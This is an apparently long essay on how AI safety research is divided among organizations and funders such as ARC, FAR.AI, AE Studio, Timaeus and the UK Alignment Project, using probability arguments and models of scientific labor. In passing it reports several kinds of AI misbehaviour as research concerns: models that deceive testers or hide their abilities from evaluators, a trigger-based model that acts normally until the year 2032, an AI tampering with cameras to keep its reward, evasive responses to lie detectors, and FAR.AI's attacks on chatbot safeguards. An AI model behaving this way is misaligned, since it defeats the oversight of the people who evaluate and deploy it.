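The calculation gives the chance that at least one of the hundred approaches is crucial, but someone would still have to try that approach and recognize that it is crucial. AE Studio listed ten ideas of its own. If each has a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is just under 10%.

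The assumption that the approaches are independent matters even more, and AE Studio acknowledged that it is a simplification. Suppose instead that all 100 approaches rest on one shared premise that has a 10% chance of being true. If the premise is true, each approach has an independent 10% chance of being crucial, and if it is false, none is. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls from 63% to 10%.

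AE Studio's ten ideas were somewhat correlated. Half drew on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces, where the company had experience. Two of these, using brain signals to train AI and mapping human values from brain data, would both fail if brain data turned out to be too crude. Some of the others, such as lobbying the government to fund research, did not depend on brain data.

The programme's approaches have since changed. 80,000 Hours' *AE Studio*, a 2026 job-board profile, lists several current ones and doesn't mention brain-computer interfaces. One is self-other overlap, which applies an idea about human empathy to AI by making a model represent itself and others more similarly. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has about 15 full-time-equivalent staff. AE Studio gives its researchers engineers, managers and computing power so that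 they can quickly find out which ideas work, much as FAR.AI does.

But AE Studio's present approaches also share the assumption that alignment will last only if it makes a model more capable, because further improvement to the model would otherwise remove it. If safe behaviour usually reduces capability somewhat, a search for methods that avoid this loss could fail however many ideas it covers.

Trying more ideas also creates more chances to do harm. One commenter on the 2023 proposal thought researchers should judge each idea by its possible damage as well as its promise. He worried that AI trained on brain signals would learn to manipulate the signals instead of doing what people wanted. AE Studio agreed that the danger was real, but said it would take precautions and that any advance in capabilities it caused by accident would be negligible compared with what the industry was already doing.

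### Agendas chosen by the same people

FAR.AI's agendas do not depend on a single technical claim, but a small group of people chooses them. At its launch as the Fund for Alignment Research, it called itself "more opinionated" than another charity that provided services to researchers. If too many people wanted its engineers, it would favor the agendas it considered most promising.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, moved his research from value learning and robustness to hidden or deceptive behaviour, according to his staff profile. FAR.AI's research headings moved in much the same direction. He may have led the organization there, or he and his colleagues may have responded to the same evidence. In either case, a mistake in his judgement could affect several agendas at once.

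In the Cognitive Revolution interview, for example, Gleave said he expected AI systems to outcompete well-run organizations of people and AI only around 2040. FAR.AI's plan to take methods from first experiment to government guidelines makes sense if there are years to do it. If superintelligence arrives within a year, as Christiano thinks it might, FAR.AI's work on both lie detectors and safeguards could come too late.

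The two agendas also share a technical weakness. Gleave says in the interview that the training methods he discusses don't deal very well with a model that is already extremely deceptive after its initial training. Such a model could also hide its abilities from evaluators, and FAR.AI's researchers have found this behaviour hard to detect reliably.

An organization can reduce the problem by hiring people who bring their own agendas. FAR.AI offers its research leads a team, control over their research direction and the chance to direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. But it selects those leads, and it asks each of them to explain how their work would change real-world practice. Candidates who disagree with Gleave about methods can still be hired, but disagreeing about what counts as success will make it harder. The 2022 arrangement had less of this problem, because some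 of the researchers who used the fund's engineers had university posts and could continue with an agenda that the fund's leaders disliked.

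## The case for narrow organizations in a diversified field

FAR.AI and AE Studio each pursue several research agendas. A third view is that each organization should commit to one agenda, while funders and the field as a whole diversify across organizations. ARC can then focus entirely on heuristic explanations because other groups are working on other ideas. If its agenda fails, ARC may have to close or change direction, but the field loses only one of many agendas.

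Christiano comes close to this view when he says that some gambles would pay off if every project of ARC's size were as promising. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a related point when her company joined a British research fund. In a February 2026 UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, she called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Neither explains who should check that the teams' assumptions differ.

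### The odds for ten bets

Christiano estimates that ARC's most ambitious goals have a 10% chance of success. If ten organizations each made one independent bet with those odds, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose all ten bets rest on a shared assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. If it is true, each bet has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, so the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. Successes tend to come together, and the extra ones add little if the field needs only one method that works.

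An eleventh bet of the same kind would raise the overall chance of success by only about one percentage point, and no number of them could raise it above 50%. A bet that didn't depend on the shared assumption would add as much even if its own chance of success were only 2%. A funder that already has the ten correlated bets should therefore prefer an unusual idea with a 3% chance to another mainstream one with a 10% chance.

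In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. The correlation between agendas is especially hard to estimate, because researchers may not notice an assumption they all share.

### When the form of an organization changes the odds

These calculations don't depend on who employs the researchers. Ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 65% chance of producing at least one success whether they are in ten organizations or in one. Dividing the bets among organizations matters only if it changes each bet's chance of success, the correlation between the bets, or how quickly people and money can move to better ones.

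Full commitment might improve each bet's chance of success. If it raised that chance from 10% to 12%, ten independent bets would have a 72% chance of at least one success. But ten small organizations also have to pay for ten sets of managers and computers. If that expense reduced each bet's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one success would be 57%.

Separate organizations can also make the bets less correlated, since an organization may collapse for reasons unrelated to its research, such as the loss of its main funder. Suppose every organization has a 20% chance of collapsing, and each bet has a 12.5% chance of success if its organization survives, which again makes 10% overall. Ten separate organizations would still have a 65% chance of at least one success, while one organization with all ten bets would have a 59% chance. A leader's bad judgement could also cause all of an organization's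 bets to fail together.

A multi-agenda organization may be able to move people faster. Suppose an early test shows whether the shared assumption in the earlier example is true. If it is false, all ten teams switch to new, independent bets with a 10% chance each. The overall chance of success rises from 45% to 77%. If switching takes so long that the new bets have only a 5% chance each, the overall chance is 65%.

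The director of one large organization could order all ten teams to switch. With ten narrow organizations, each director would have to accept that their founding idea was wrong, or a funder would have to stop funding them and find other groups to support.

### How many people should work on the less promising method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked when a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either from X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. If only model-building can solve the problem, they never find the answer.

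In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. If the community has N workers, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

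For example, with 100 researchers, a k of 0.05, and two methods whose p is 60% and 30%, the formula assigns 57 researchers to the better method and 43 to the other, which gives an 83% chance of success. If all 100 used the better method, the chance would be 60%. A community of ten, however, should put everyone on the better method, because with so few people, each one adds more there than on the other. A community should divide its researchers only when kN is greater than ln(p₁/p₂).

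Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. If each method in the example needed all 100 researchers to reach its full chance of success, an even split would give a 45% chance that at least one succeeds, while putting everyone on the better one would give 60%. If each needed only 40, the community could fully staff both and have a 90% chance. ARC describes its own work as cumulative in roughly this way. So even if the field should diversify, it should start only as many projects of this kind as it can staff properly.

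Scientists might divide themselves sensibly between methods without anyone directing them. Kitcher imagines that they all want a prize, and that everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method therefore becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the first example, about 72 of the 100 researchers would choose the better method, and the chance of success would be 81%, close to the best possible.

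This fails when a method needs many people to make progress, because one person who leaves the popular method can achieve little alone. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory directors who can move a whole group. The founders of a narrow organization do something similar when they recruit a team for a neglected approach. But a multi-agenda organization can also reassign a team, so this argument supports having organizations but doesn't favor either form.

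Kitcher's model assumes that chemists know each method's chance of success and can recognize a correct answer. AI safety researchers often lack both abilities, since an AI system that passes every safety test may be deceiving its testers. Kitcher's model also considers only the choice between methods, so it gives the best number of people for each method but not the best number of organizations.

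Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of researchers depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an "invisible hand". In AI safety, funders are among the most important of these institutions because a new organization can rarely start without them.

### Stubbornness and limited communication

Kitcher's basic model leaves out how researchers change their minds as results come in. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in work published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with the example of doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse.

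In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug that seems better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with. A run of bad luck can lead everyone to give up the new drug. After that, nobody collects more evidence about it, so the community never discovers its mistake.

Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner than groups in which each member heard from only two others, but they were wrong more often. When fewer people see an unlucky result, someone is more likely to keep testing the new drug until its advantage becomes clear. In 2010 he found that strong initial beliefs could also keep a group from giving up too early. However, if members held strong initial beliefs and were also poorly connected, they often failed to agree before the simulation ended. Zollman concluded that a variety of approaches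 is useful only for a time.

A single-agenda organization is similarly stubborn, because its staff keep working on its agenda after other researchers have lost interest. Zollman's results suggest that this could help the field, as long as the organization eventually responds to the evidence. ARC has not yet named a result that would lead it to abandon its whole agenda.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data per round and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it slowed learning. They repeated the simulations at least 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with between 4 and 100 researchers and a better option that worked between 50.1% and 70% of the time. A community can also protect itself by collecting more data in each round, which doesn't require anyone to miss useful results.

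Many AI safety agendas have few researchers and little decisive evidence, so the field may meet some of these conditions. But nobody knows whether its agendas are almost equally promising. Rosenstock and colleagues use the models to identify effects that might occur in real communities and deserve further study, not to recommend policy.

The simulated doctors can also return to the new drug whenever they like, but restarting an AI safety agenda could take years if its organization closes, because the staff find other jobs and some of their knowledge is lost. This gives funders a reason to keep supporting a small group with an unpopular agenda. However, the simulations do not include budgets, so they cannot show whether that money would do more good elsewhere.

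### The Alignment Project

Besides doing its own research, the UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research elsewhere. The Project launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million averages about £450,000 per funded project.

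The projects are varied enough that some could fail without stopping others. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make them easier to steer. If that procedure failed on large models, the economists could still carry on.

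The selection criteria in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* do not ensure that funded projects would fail for different reasons. The five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and the team's ability to deliver. Each concerns a single proposal, so ten excellent proposals with the same hidden weakness could all meet them. The innovation criterion does favor unusual ideas, and the board that reviewed the final proposals may have considered shared weaknesses anyway.

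The Project also divides its money into small grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million. The entire £27 million was worth about $36 million, which is within the range that Rodriques and Marblestone proposed for one focused research organization. Sixty small grants can test many ideas, but few could support a team for the years of cumulative work that ARC describes. Many of the grants also go to academics, who can have other research to fall back on. The Project therefore funds a portfolio of projects rather than the committed organizations that the third view calls for.

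A funder can usually change how it divides its money when it awards new grants. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second round of its alignment fund that summer. *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page, later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Those grants could still support the most successful projects, but without them or a second round, the fund would have no regular way to expand those projects.

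### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, comes closer to the third view because it supports whole organizations as well as projects. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in research areas that the foundation had listed with its technical advisers. Granted AI, a grant-search site, counts 21 areas in the call. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, on anything from access to AI models to seed funding for new research organizations.

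Open Philanthropy also funds single-agenda organizations. Its list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which studies singular learning theory. That is about 4% of the planned spending on the 2025 call. If the theory turned out to be useless for safety, the foundation would lose only a small part of its investment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, includes the theory as one of many approaches.

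Coefficient Giving looks for projects to fund as well as taking applications. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the work of trainees whom the foundation's staff supervise. The trainees assess projects by their importance, how neglected they are and how likely they are to make progress. They also interview outside experts and try to interest potential grantees in neglected work. This should help the foundation find approaches that are missing, but two neglected ideas can still share the same false assumption.

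A large foundation can also leave an area quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI and forecasting closed to applicants on February 7, 2026. Eighteen days later, the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposed projects than planned. Such a cut counts as rebalancing only if the money goes to more promising work. An organization that depends on one funder also risks losing its funding before it has had time to test its approach.

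### A few funders with similar views

Funders can diversify the field only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three funders each have a 70% chance of rejecting a good but unfamiliar idea. If they decide independently, all three will reject it 34% of the time. If they all think alike, they will all reject it 70% of the time, as often as a single funder would.

AI safety has few large funders. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the news publication Transformer, describes Open Philanthropy as the largest philanthropic funder of this work, with about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. The article reports that the British agency ARIA had put £59 million into a single programme, Safeguarded AI. That is more than twice what the Alignment Project later had for all 60 of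 its projects, so one agency's decision could outweigh the Project's entire effort to diversify.

ARIA also supports the Alignment Project, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, and several governments and charities. These funders could bring in different opinions, and each may score the full applications by its own criteria, but they all choose from one shortlist. If the first reviewers reject an unusual idea, the other funders may never consider it.

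There is some evidence that the Project's advisers share an outlook. The UK AI Security Institute quotes seven of them on the fund's website, and two of these, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, describe the Project's approach as seeking provable guarantees. The others include a neuroscientist and Buck Shlegeris, whose organization, Redwood Research, is known for work on control. The advisers are unlikely to agree on one best method, but they could still share assumptions about which problems matter.

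According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, some topics have more detailed descriptions largely because the institute or its collaborators have already worked on them. The institute says the extra detail doesn't mean these topics are more important, and it plans to expand the others. Until it does, researchers will probably find it easier to write a strong proposal on a topic the institute already knows well.

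### Whether funders can replace managers

A manager can see an experiment fail within days, while a funder often learns of the failure from a report by a grantee who wants the next payment. The Alignment Project normally pays its grantees each month after they report on agreed milestones. This protects public money, but a researcher who begins to doubt the whole idea may find it safer to complete the milestones than to propose stopping.

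The institute reduces this problem by offering each project support from one of its own researchers, who can notice difficulties that a written report leaves out. Before the final decision, shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. This close contact gives a funder more of the information a manager has, but it could also make the projects more correlated, because the same small group of experts advises all of them.

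Managers may know more than funders, but they also have more to lose. If the head of a single-agenda organization gives up its agenda, they may have to dismiss the staff or close. A funder can stop one grant and still have dozens of others, so it may judge the evidence more calmly. It can also compare similar projects in different organizations, which individual managers usually cannot.

Even if every funder judges its own grants well, nobody is responsible for the field's whole portfolio. One funder may ignore an idea because it seems too theoretical, and another because it needs more than £1 million. Each can assume that someone else will pay. A multi-agenda organization has a similar problem on a smaller scale, but its director can assign a team to the missing work.

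Funders could make such gaps easier to find by publishing, with each grant, the assumption that would have to be true for the research to make AI safer. They could then see which assumptions most of the field depends on and look for work that would still be useful if one of them proved false. Arb Research already catalogues the reasoning behind many agendas, but it cannot make funders pay for the missing work.

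## Whether focus produces deeper research

The case for single-agenda organizations depends on the claim that a group gets further on a hard problem if it works on little else. Research records are a rough test of this claim. Deep research should build on itself over several years and produce tools that other people find worth using. The researchers should also set milestones they could fail to reach, because otherwise years of activity can look like progress. In AI safety, the results should eventually apply to frontier models, the most capable systems companies are building.

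ARC and Timaeus have narrow enough agendas to test the claim, and FAR.AI provides a contrast.

### ARC's path to its present goal

ARC's first major report, in 2021, was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and earns a reward whenever the cameras show the diamond in its vault. If the diamond were stolen, the AI could earn the same reward by tampering with the cameras so that they still showed it. ARC wanted a way to make such a system disclose the theft, even though nobody could use the cameras to check its answer.

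According to the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC next began to work, in 2022, on heuristic explanations and on a use for them called mechanistic anomaly detection. If people could explain why the diamond normally appears on camera, they might notice when it appears for a different reason. ARC later developed a way to score explanations and studied how to estimate the probability of rare outputs. By then it had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report.

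In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to estimating a network's average behaviour better than random sampling can. ARC acknowledges that until then it had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to estimate the probability of rare events. If an event happens on one input in a million, a tester needs about a million runs on average to see it once, and has a 37% chance of not seeing it in that many. Measuring its probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs. A mechanistic estimate would avoid most of these runs by deducing the probability from the network's structure, for example by multiplying the probabilities of independent conditions.

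An event that is rare in testing can become common later. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton (2025) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC had tested early methods for such problems on language models with one to four layers. ARC reports that its method beat simple sampling but not methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the rare output.

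### Beating sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, studies simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with weights set at random, as they are before training. ARC's algorithm starts from the known statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them.

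In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs. With about as much computation as N random runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. If N were 10,000, that would be enough for the one-in-a-million event. However, the algorithm often took longer than sampling on a real computer, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize its code for the hardware.

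This result is good evidence that ARC's work accumulates. ARC published the basic algorithm, cumulant propagation, in the appendix of a 2022 paper. Four years later it found the details that made the algorithm beat sampling, and it credits the new goal for this. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops related methods for several other problems, including how often a random logical formula is true. None of these problems has learned parameters.

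Training makes estimation much harder. Simple statistics capture most of what matters in a random network, but training can make complicated relationships among many units important. ARC hopes that an explanation, updated at every training step, could identify which relationships the algorithm should track. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and updating the explanation as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

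ARC wants to record a network's structure as training creates it, because studying only the finished network may not reveal that structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, even a perfect method for reading weights would be no better than running the network. ARC doesn't yet know what form the record should take. One possibility is a series of short programs that could each produce the network, with the longer ones taking less time to run.

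The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not completed even the base case. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC has opened the problem to the public in a contest run with the competition site AIcrowd. It strongly expects mechanistic methods to win, but the contest accepts any method, including sampling, so the results could show that ARC is wrong.

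The contest attracted a lot of work from outside ARC. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of contestants' methods, cites one participant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists an October 2026 deadline for the final phase and $150,000 in prizes across both phases. It is hard to judge how many people would have worked on the problem without the prizes, but outsiders could enter only because ARC had turned a vague question about explanations into a problem with a score.

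ARC's sharper questions have also produced a clear failure. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC believed a "bold conjecture" that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method as the computing budget grows. With sampling, the squared error after n runs is V/n, where V is the variance of the output, so the sum of the errors over all n is V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. ARC's precise version of the conjecture was that a mechanistic estimate could always keep this sum finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over sampling.

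Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had achieved the speedup on several problems, including random logical formulas, but in December 2026 *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reported a counterexample showing that it is not always possible. The counterexample does not refute ARC's original conjecture, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in a collaboration with ARC. ARC's staff had spent years reaching a question this precise, but answering it did not require a large team that had worked on nothing else.

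### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made much less progress on trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the values that training adjusts. Many of the models are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a random list.

One of these models has 10 parameters and chooses between two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network follows a simple formula, and calculated that the model makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. This is very close to the measured rate, which would take tens of thousands of random runs to estimate. A similar analysis worked for a model with 32 parameters, though ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands that model.

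The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, chooses from ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the model's 16 hidden units compute, and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other units are more densely connected, and ARC could not use its partial understanding to estimate the trained model's accuracy as well as sampling does.

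Christiano told a commenter on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He apparently doesn't count the hand analysis of the smallest models, because ARC is looking for an automatic method that keeps working as models grow. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large as the one ARC failed to explain.

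The commenter replied that he had already calculated the 432-parameter model's exact accuracy from its weights, and offered to show ARC his private code. ARC's challenge also requires a method to be as efficient as sampling and to work on average over many similar networks, so an exact answer for one model might not be enough. If his method meets the challenge, an outsider will have reached ARC's milestone first, which would weaken the case for a dedicated group.

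Other researchers have changed their goal because complete explanations are difficult to produce. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. ARC kept the ambitious goal. Having no other agenda to turn to may have made this easier, but persistence will produce deeper research only if the goal is achievable.

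### Matolcsi's critique and ARC's reply

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which he wrote with ARC's support, focuses on facts that a model learns from data and that have no explanation inside the model. Random networks avoid this problem, which he considered the most likely cause of failure.

A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The historical reasons they appeared together are outside the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if ARC accepts too many brute facts, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and then its explanations would be useless for finding deception. Matolcsi did not know how ARC could decide which brute facts to accept.

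He thought that trying to explain everything would fail too. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory of gravity. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's laws, which the model never used, before it reached anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi had similar doubts about models that use outside tools. How well a model does when it searches the internet depends partly on what is there, which nobody can read from the model's weights.

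By Matolcsi's account, the ARC team often postponed its hardest questions until it could deal with these brute facts, on which it had made little progress. After more than a year, he still couldn't present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, who understood it best. An organization can work on one idea for years while much of the understanding stays with two people. Matolcsi still thought the work might produce a useful technique, as mechanistic interpretability produced sparse autoencoders.

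One ARC researcher first replied that the group could set brute facts aside while it developed a theory of explanations. After discussion, he agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid brute facts. The commenter who later returned to ARC thought its answers had become clearer by 2026 and explained what had changed.

ARC previously expected to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept only facts about data that comes from outside the system. For chess, this means predicting how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. It hopes that one explanation, about as large as the network,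 will help answer any typical question about the network.

This reply makes ARC's failure easier to recognize, but it doesn't make success more likely. The commenter admits that the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC plans to test its ideas about real-world data once it can explain networks in closed settings, but it can't yet explain one with 432 parameters.

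### What Timaeus measures

Timaeus has a shorter record than ARC, but it began with a mature mathematical theory, singular learning theory. The main quantity Timaeus takes from it is the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a trained network's solution is.

Training moves a network's weights towards a point where the loss is low. Around that point is a region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε gets smaller, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weight settings work almost equally well, and the solution is simple by the theory's definition.

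For example, if a network has one weight w and the loss is w², the loss is below ε whenever w is between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, and λ is 1. But if the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect and λ is still 1/2. In these simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. Real networks have more complicated geometry, so finding their λ requires the theory.

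The theory also predicts when a learner will prefer a simple solution. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it fits n data points, prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 20 higher. With 1,000 data points, the complex solution's better fit lowers its total by 10, but its complexity raises it by 138, so the learner prefers the simple one. The preference reverses at about 20,000 data points.

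Timaeus and its collaborators found a similar pattern in small transformers trained on a type of prediction problem. When trained on an intermediate number of problems, the networks first learned a general method and later replaced it with one that memorized the training problems. Timaeus explains this as a competition between accuracy and complexity. The theory describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks with gradient descent, so experiments like this are needed to test whether the theory applies.

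Other experiments found that small language models learn in distinct stages. They first learn simple patterns, such as which words tend to follow each other, and later learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Changes in λ revealed some boundaries between stages that the loss did not show. Versions of λ for individual parts of a network also showed that some parts specialized in matching brackets and others in computer code.

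Estimating λ means taking many samples, each made by randomly moving the weights near the trained solution and measuring how the loss changes. Timaeus had worried that large models would need far too many samples. By early 2025 it had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters, and a few hundred samples often gave consistent results.

Timaeus's experiments supported the theory as science, but the organization acknowledged that they had not established that the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that understanding gained this way would make AI safer. By April 2025, it intended to complete projects on two practical questions: whether λ could distinguish a model that has memorized the answers to a test from one that can solve the problems, and how far someone could compress a model's weights to steal them. It also hoped to demonstrate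 concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

Timaeus also planned to measure how individual parts of a network respond to small changes in the training data. In 2025, its researchers used these responses to distinguish groups of units with different functions in a transformer with three million parameters. In 2026, they turned to patterning, and were able to speed up or delay the formation of one mechanism in a small language model by changing its mix of training data. Each step built on the one before, as one would expect if focus produces deeper research. But these networks are hundreds of times smaller than the largest on which Timaeus had estimated λ, so the experiments don't show that Timaeus can control the behaviour of a frontier model.

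### FAR.AI's work on attacks and deception

FAR.AI has also followed one question for years. In 2022, its researchers and their academic collaborators trained a program that reliably beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting positions KataGo misjudged. They later tested three kinds of defence, and by 2024 had found new attacks that defeated all three. The work showed that a system can be far better than people at a task on average and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

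FAR.AI then applied its experience to attacking the safeguards of commercial language models, and by 2026 it was testing systems for developers and the EU AI Office. Attacking a chatbot requires quite different methods from attacking a Go program, so the later work drew more on the same research question and the team's experience than on a shared theory.

Its work on deception has a shorter history. Cundy and Gleave found in a 2025 study that training with lie detectors can make models either honest or evasive, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches. In late 2025 FAR.AI was still planning tests on much larger models, which could turn this work into a cumulative programme like the one on attacks.

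### Comparing the records

| Sign of depth | ARC | Timaeus | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative work | Since 2021, with several changes of method | Since 2023, on one theory | Since 2022 on attacks, more recently on deception |
| Use by others | Public test models and a contest | Joint projects with the UK AI Security Institute | Testing for AI developers and the EU AI Office |
| Milestones that could be failed | Match sampling on a 432-parameter model | Dated goals for 2025 | Break a system, or build a defence that survives attack |
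| Relevance to frontier models | None demonstrated yet | Measurements on models with billions of parameters, but unproved benefits for safety | Weaknesses found in commercial models |

ARC and Timaeus, the two single-agenda organizations, have developed theories further than FAR.AI, which has no comparable theory of why attacks succeed. ARC spent years on questions it could not yet state precisely, and an organization that judged projects by early results might well have dropped them. Timaeus moved from testing a theory to measuring large networks, and then to changing how small ones develop.

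FAR.AI's work on attacks has nevertheless lasted almost as long as ARC's agenda, and it has had more effect on systems that people use. An organization can therefore sustain one line of research for years while running others. The records support a narrower claim, that focus may help most when a problem requires a theory and offers few useful results along the way.

Milestones are also easier to judge in some fields than in others. An attack on a Go program either wins or loses, so FAR.AI could learn quickly whether an idea worked. ARC had to spend years finding a test as clear. A count of successes would favor FAR.AI partly because it chose a problem where success is easier to recognize.

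### Why the records cannot show that focus was the cause

Founders choose an organization's form to suit the research they already want to do. Christiano wanted to work on a long-term theoretical problem, and Timaeus's founders believed in singular learning theory from the start. They might have done similar work in a university or a larger organization. Gleave set up FAR.AI to support many agendas, so its record partly reflects his preference for trying things quickly. Comparing the three organizations therefore cannot separate the effect of focus from the effect of the researchers who prefer it.

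Failed projects are also harder to find than successful ones. Suppose 20 narrow groups start work, 2 produce impressive theories, and the other 18 close without publishing much. Anyone who later studies the surviving groups will conclude that focus nearly always leads to depth. Failures at broad organizations can also be hard to see, because an agenda can disappear from a website while the organization continues, as value alignment did at FAR.AI.

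A better test would follow the same researchers as their organization became narrower or broader. ARC comes close, since it housed both its theory group and the evaluation team that became METR until 2023. If having a single agenda mattered most, the theory group's work should have improved soon after the split. Instead, a researcher who had first worked at ARC in 2022 wrote in ARC's 2025 account that current progress was the fastest he had seen, and gave most of the credit to the new goal of beating random sampling.

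This is one insider's impression, from a post that also advertised jobs. Matolcsi says the two groups' work had always been completely separate, so the split may not have changed much. But if the impression is right, ARC's theory group worked on a single agenda for years before it found a goal that made rapid progress possible.

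## What happens to an organization when its single bet disappoints

Some groups may never find a goal like the one that sped up ARC's work. An organization whose bet disappoints can close, switch to another agenda, or try a new method on the same problem. It can also continue with the bet if its leaders think the evidence against it is too weak to justify stopping.

ARC is carrying on for now, although Christiano thinks it may well find out by August 2027 if its main bet is wrong.

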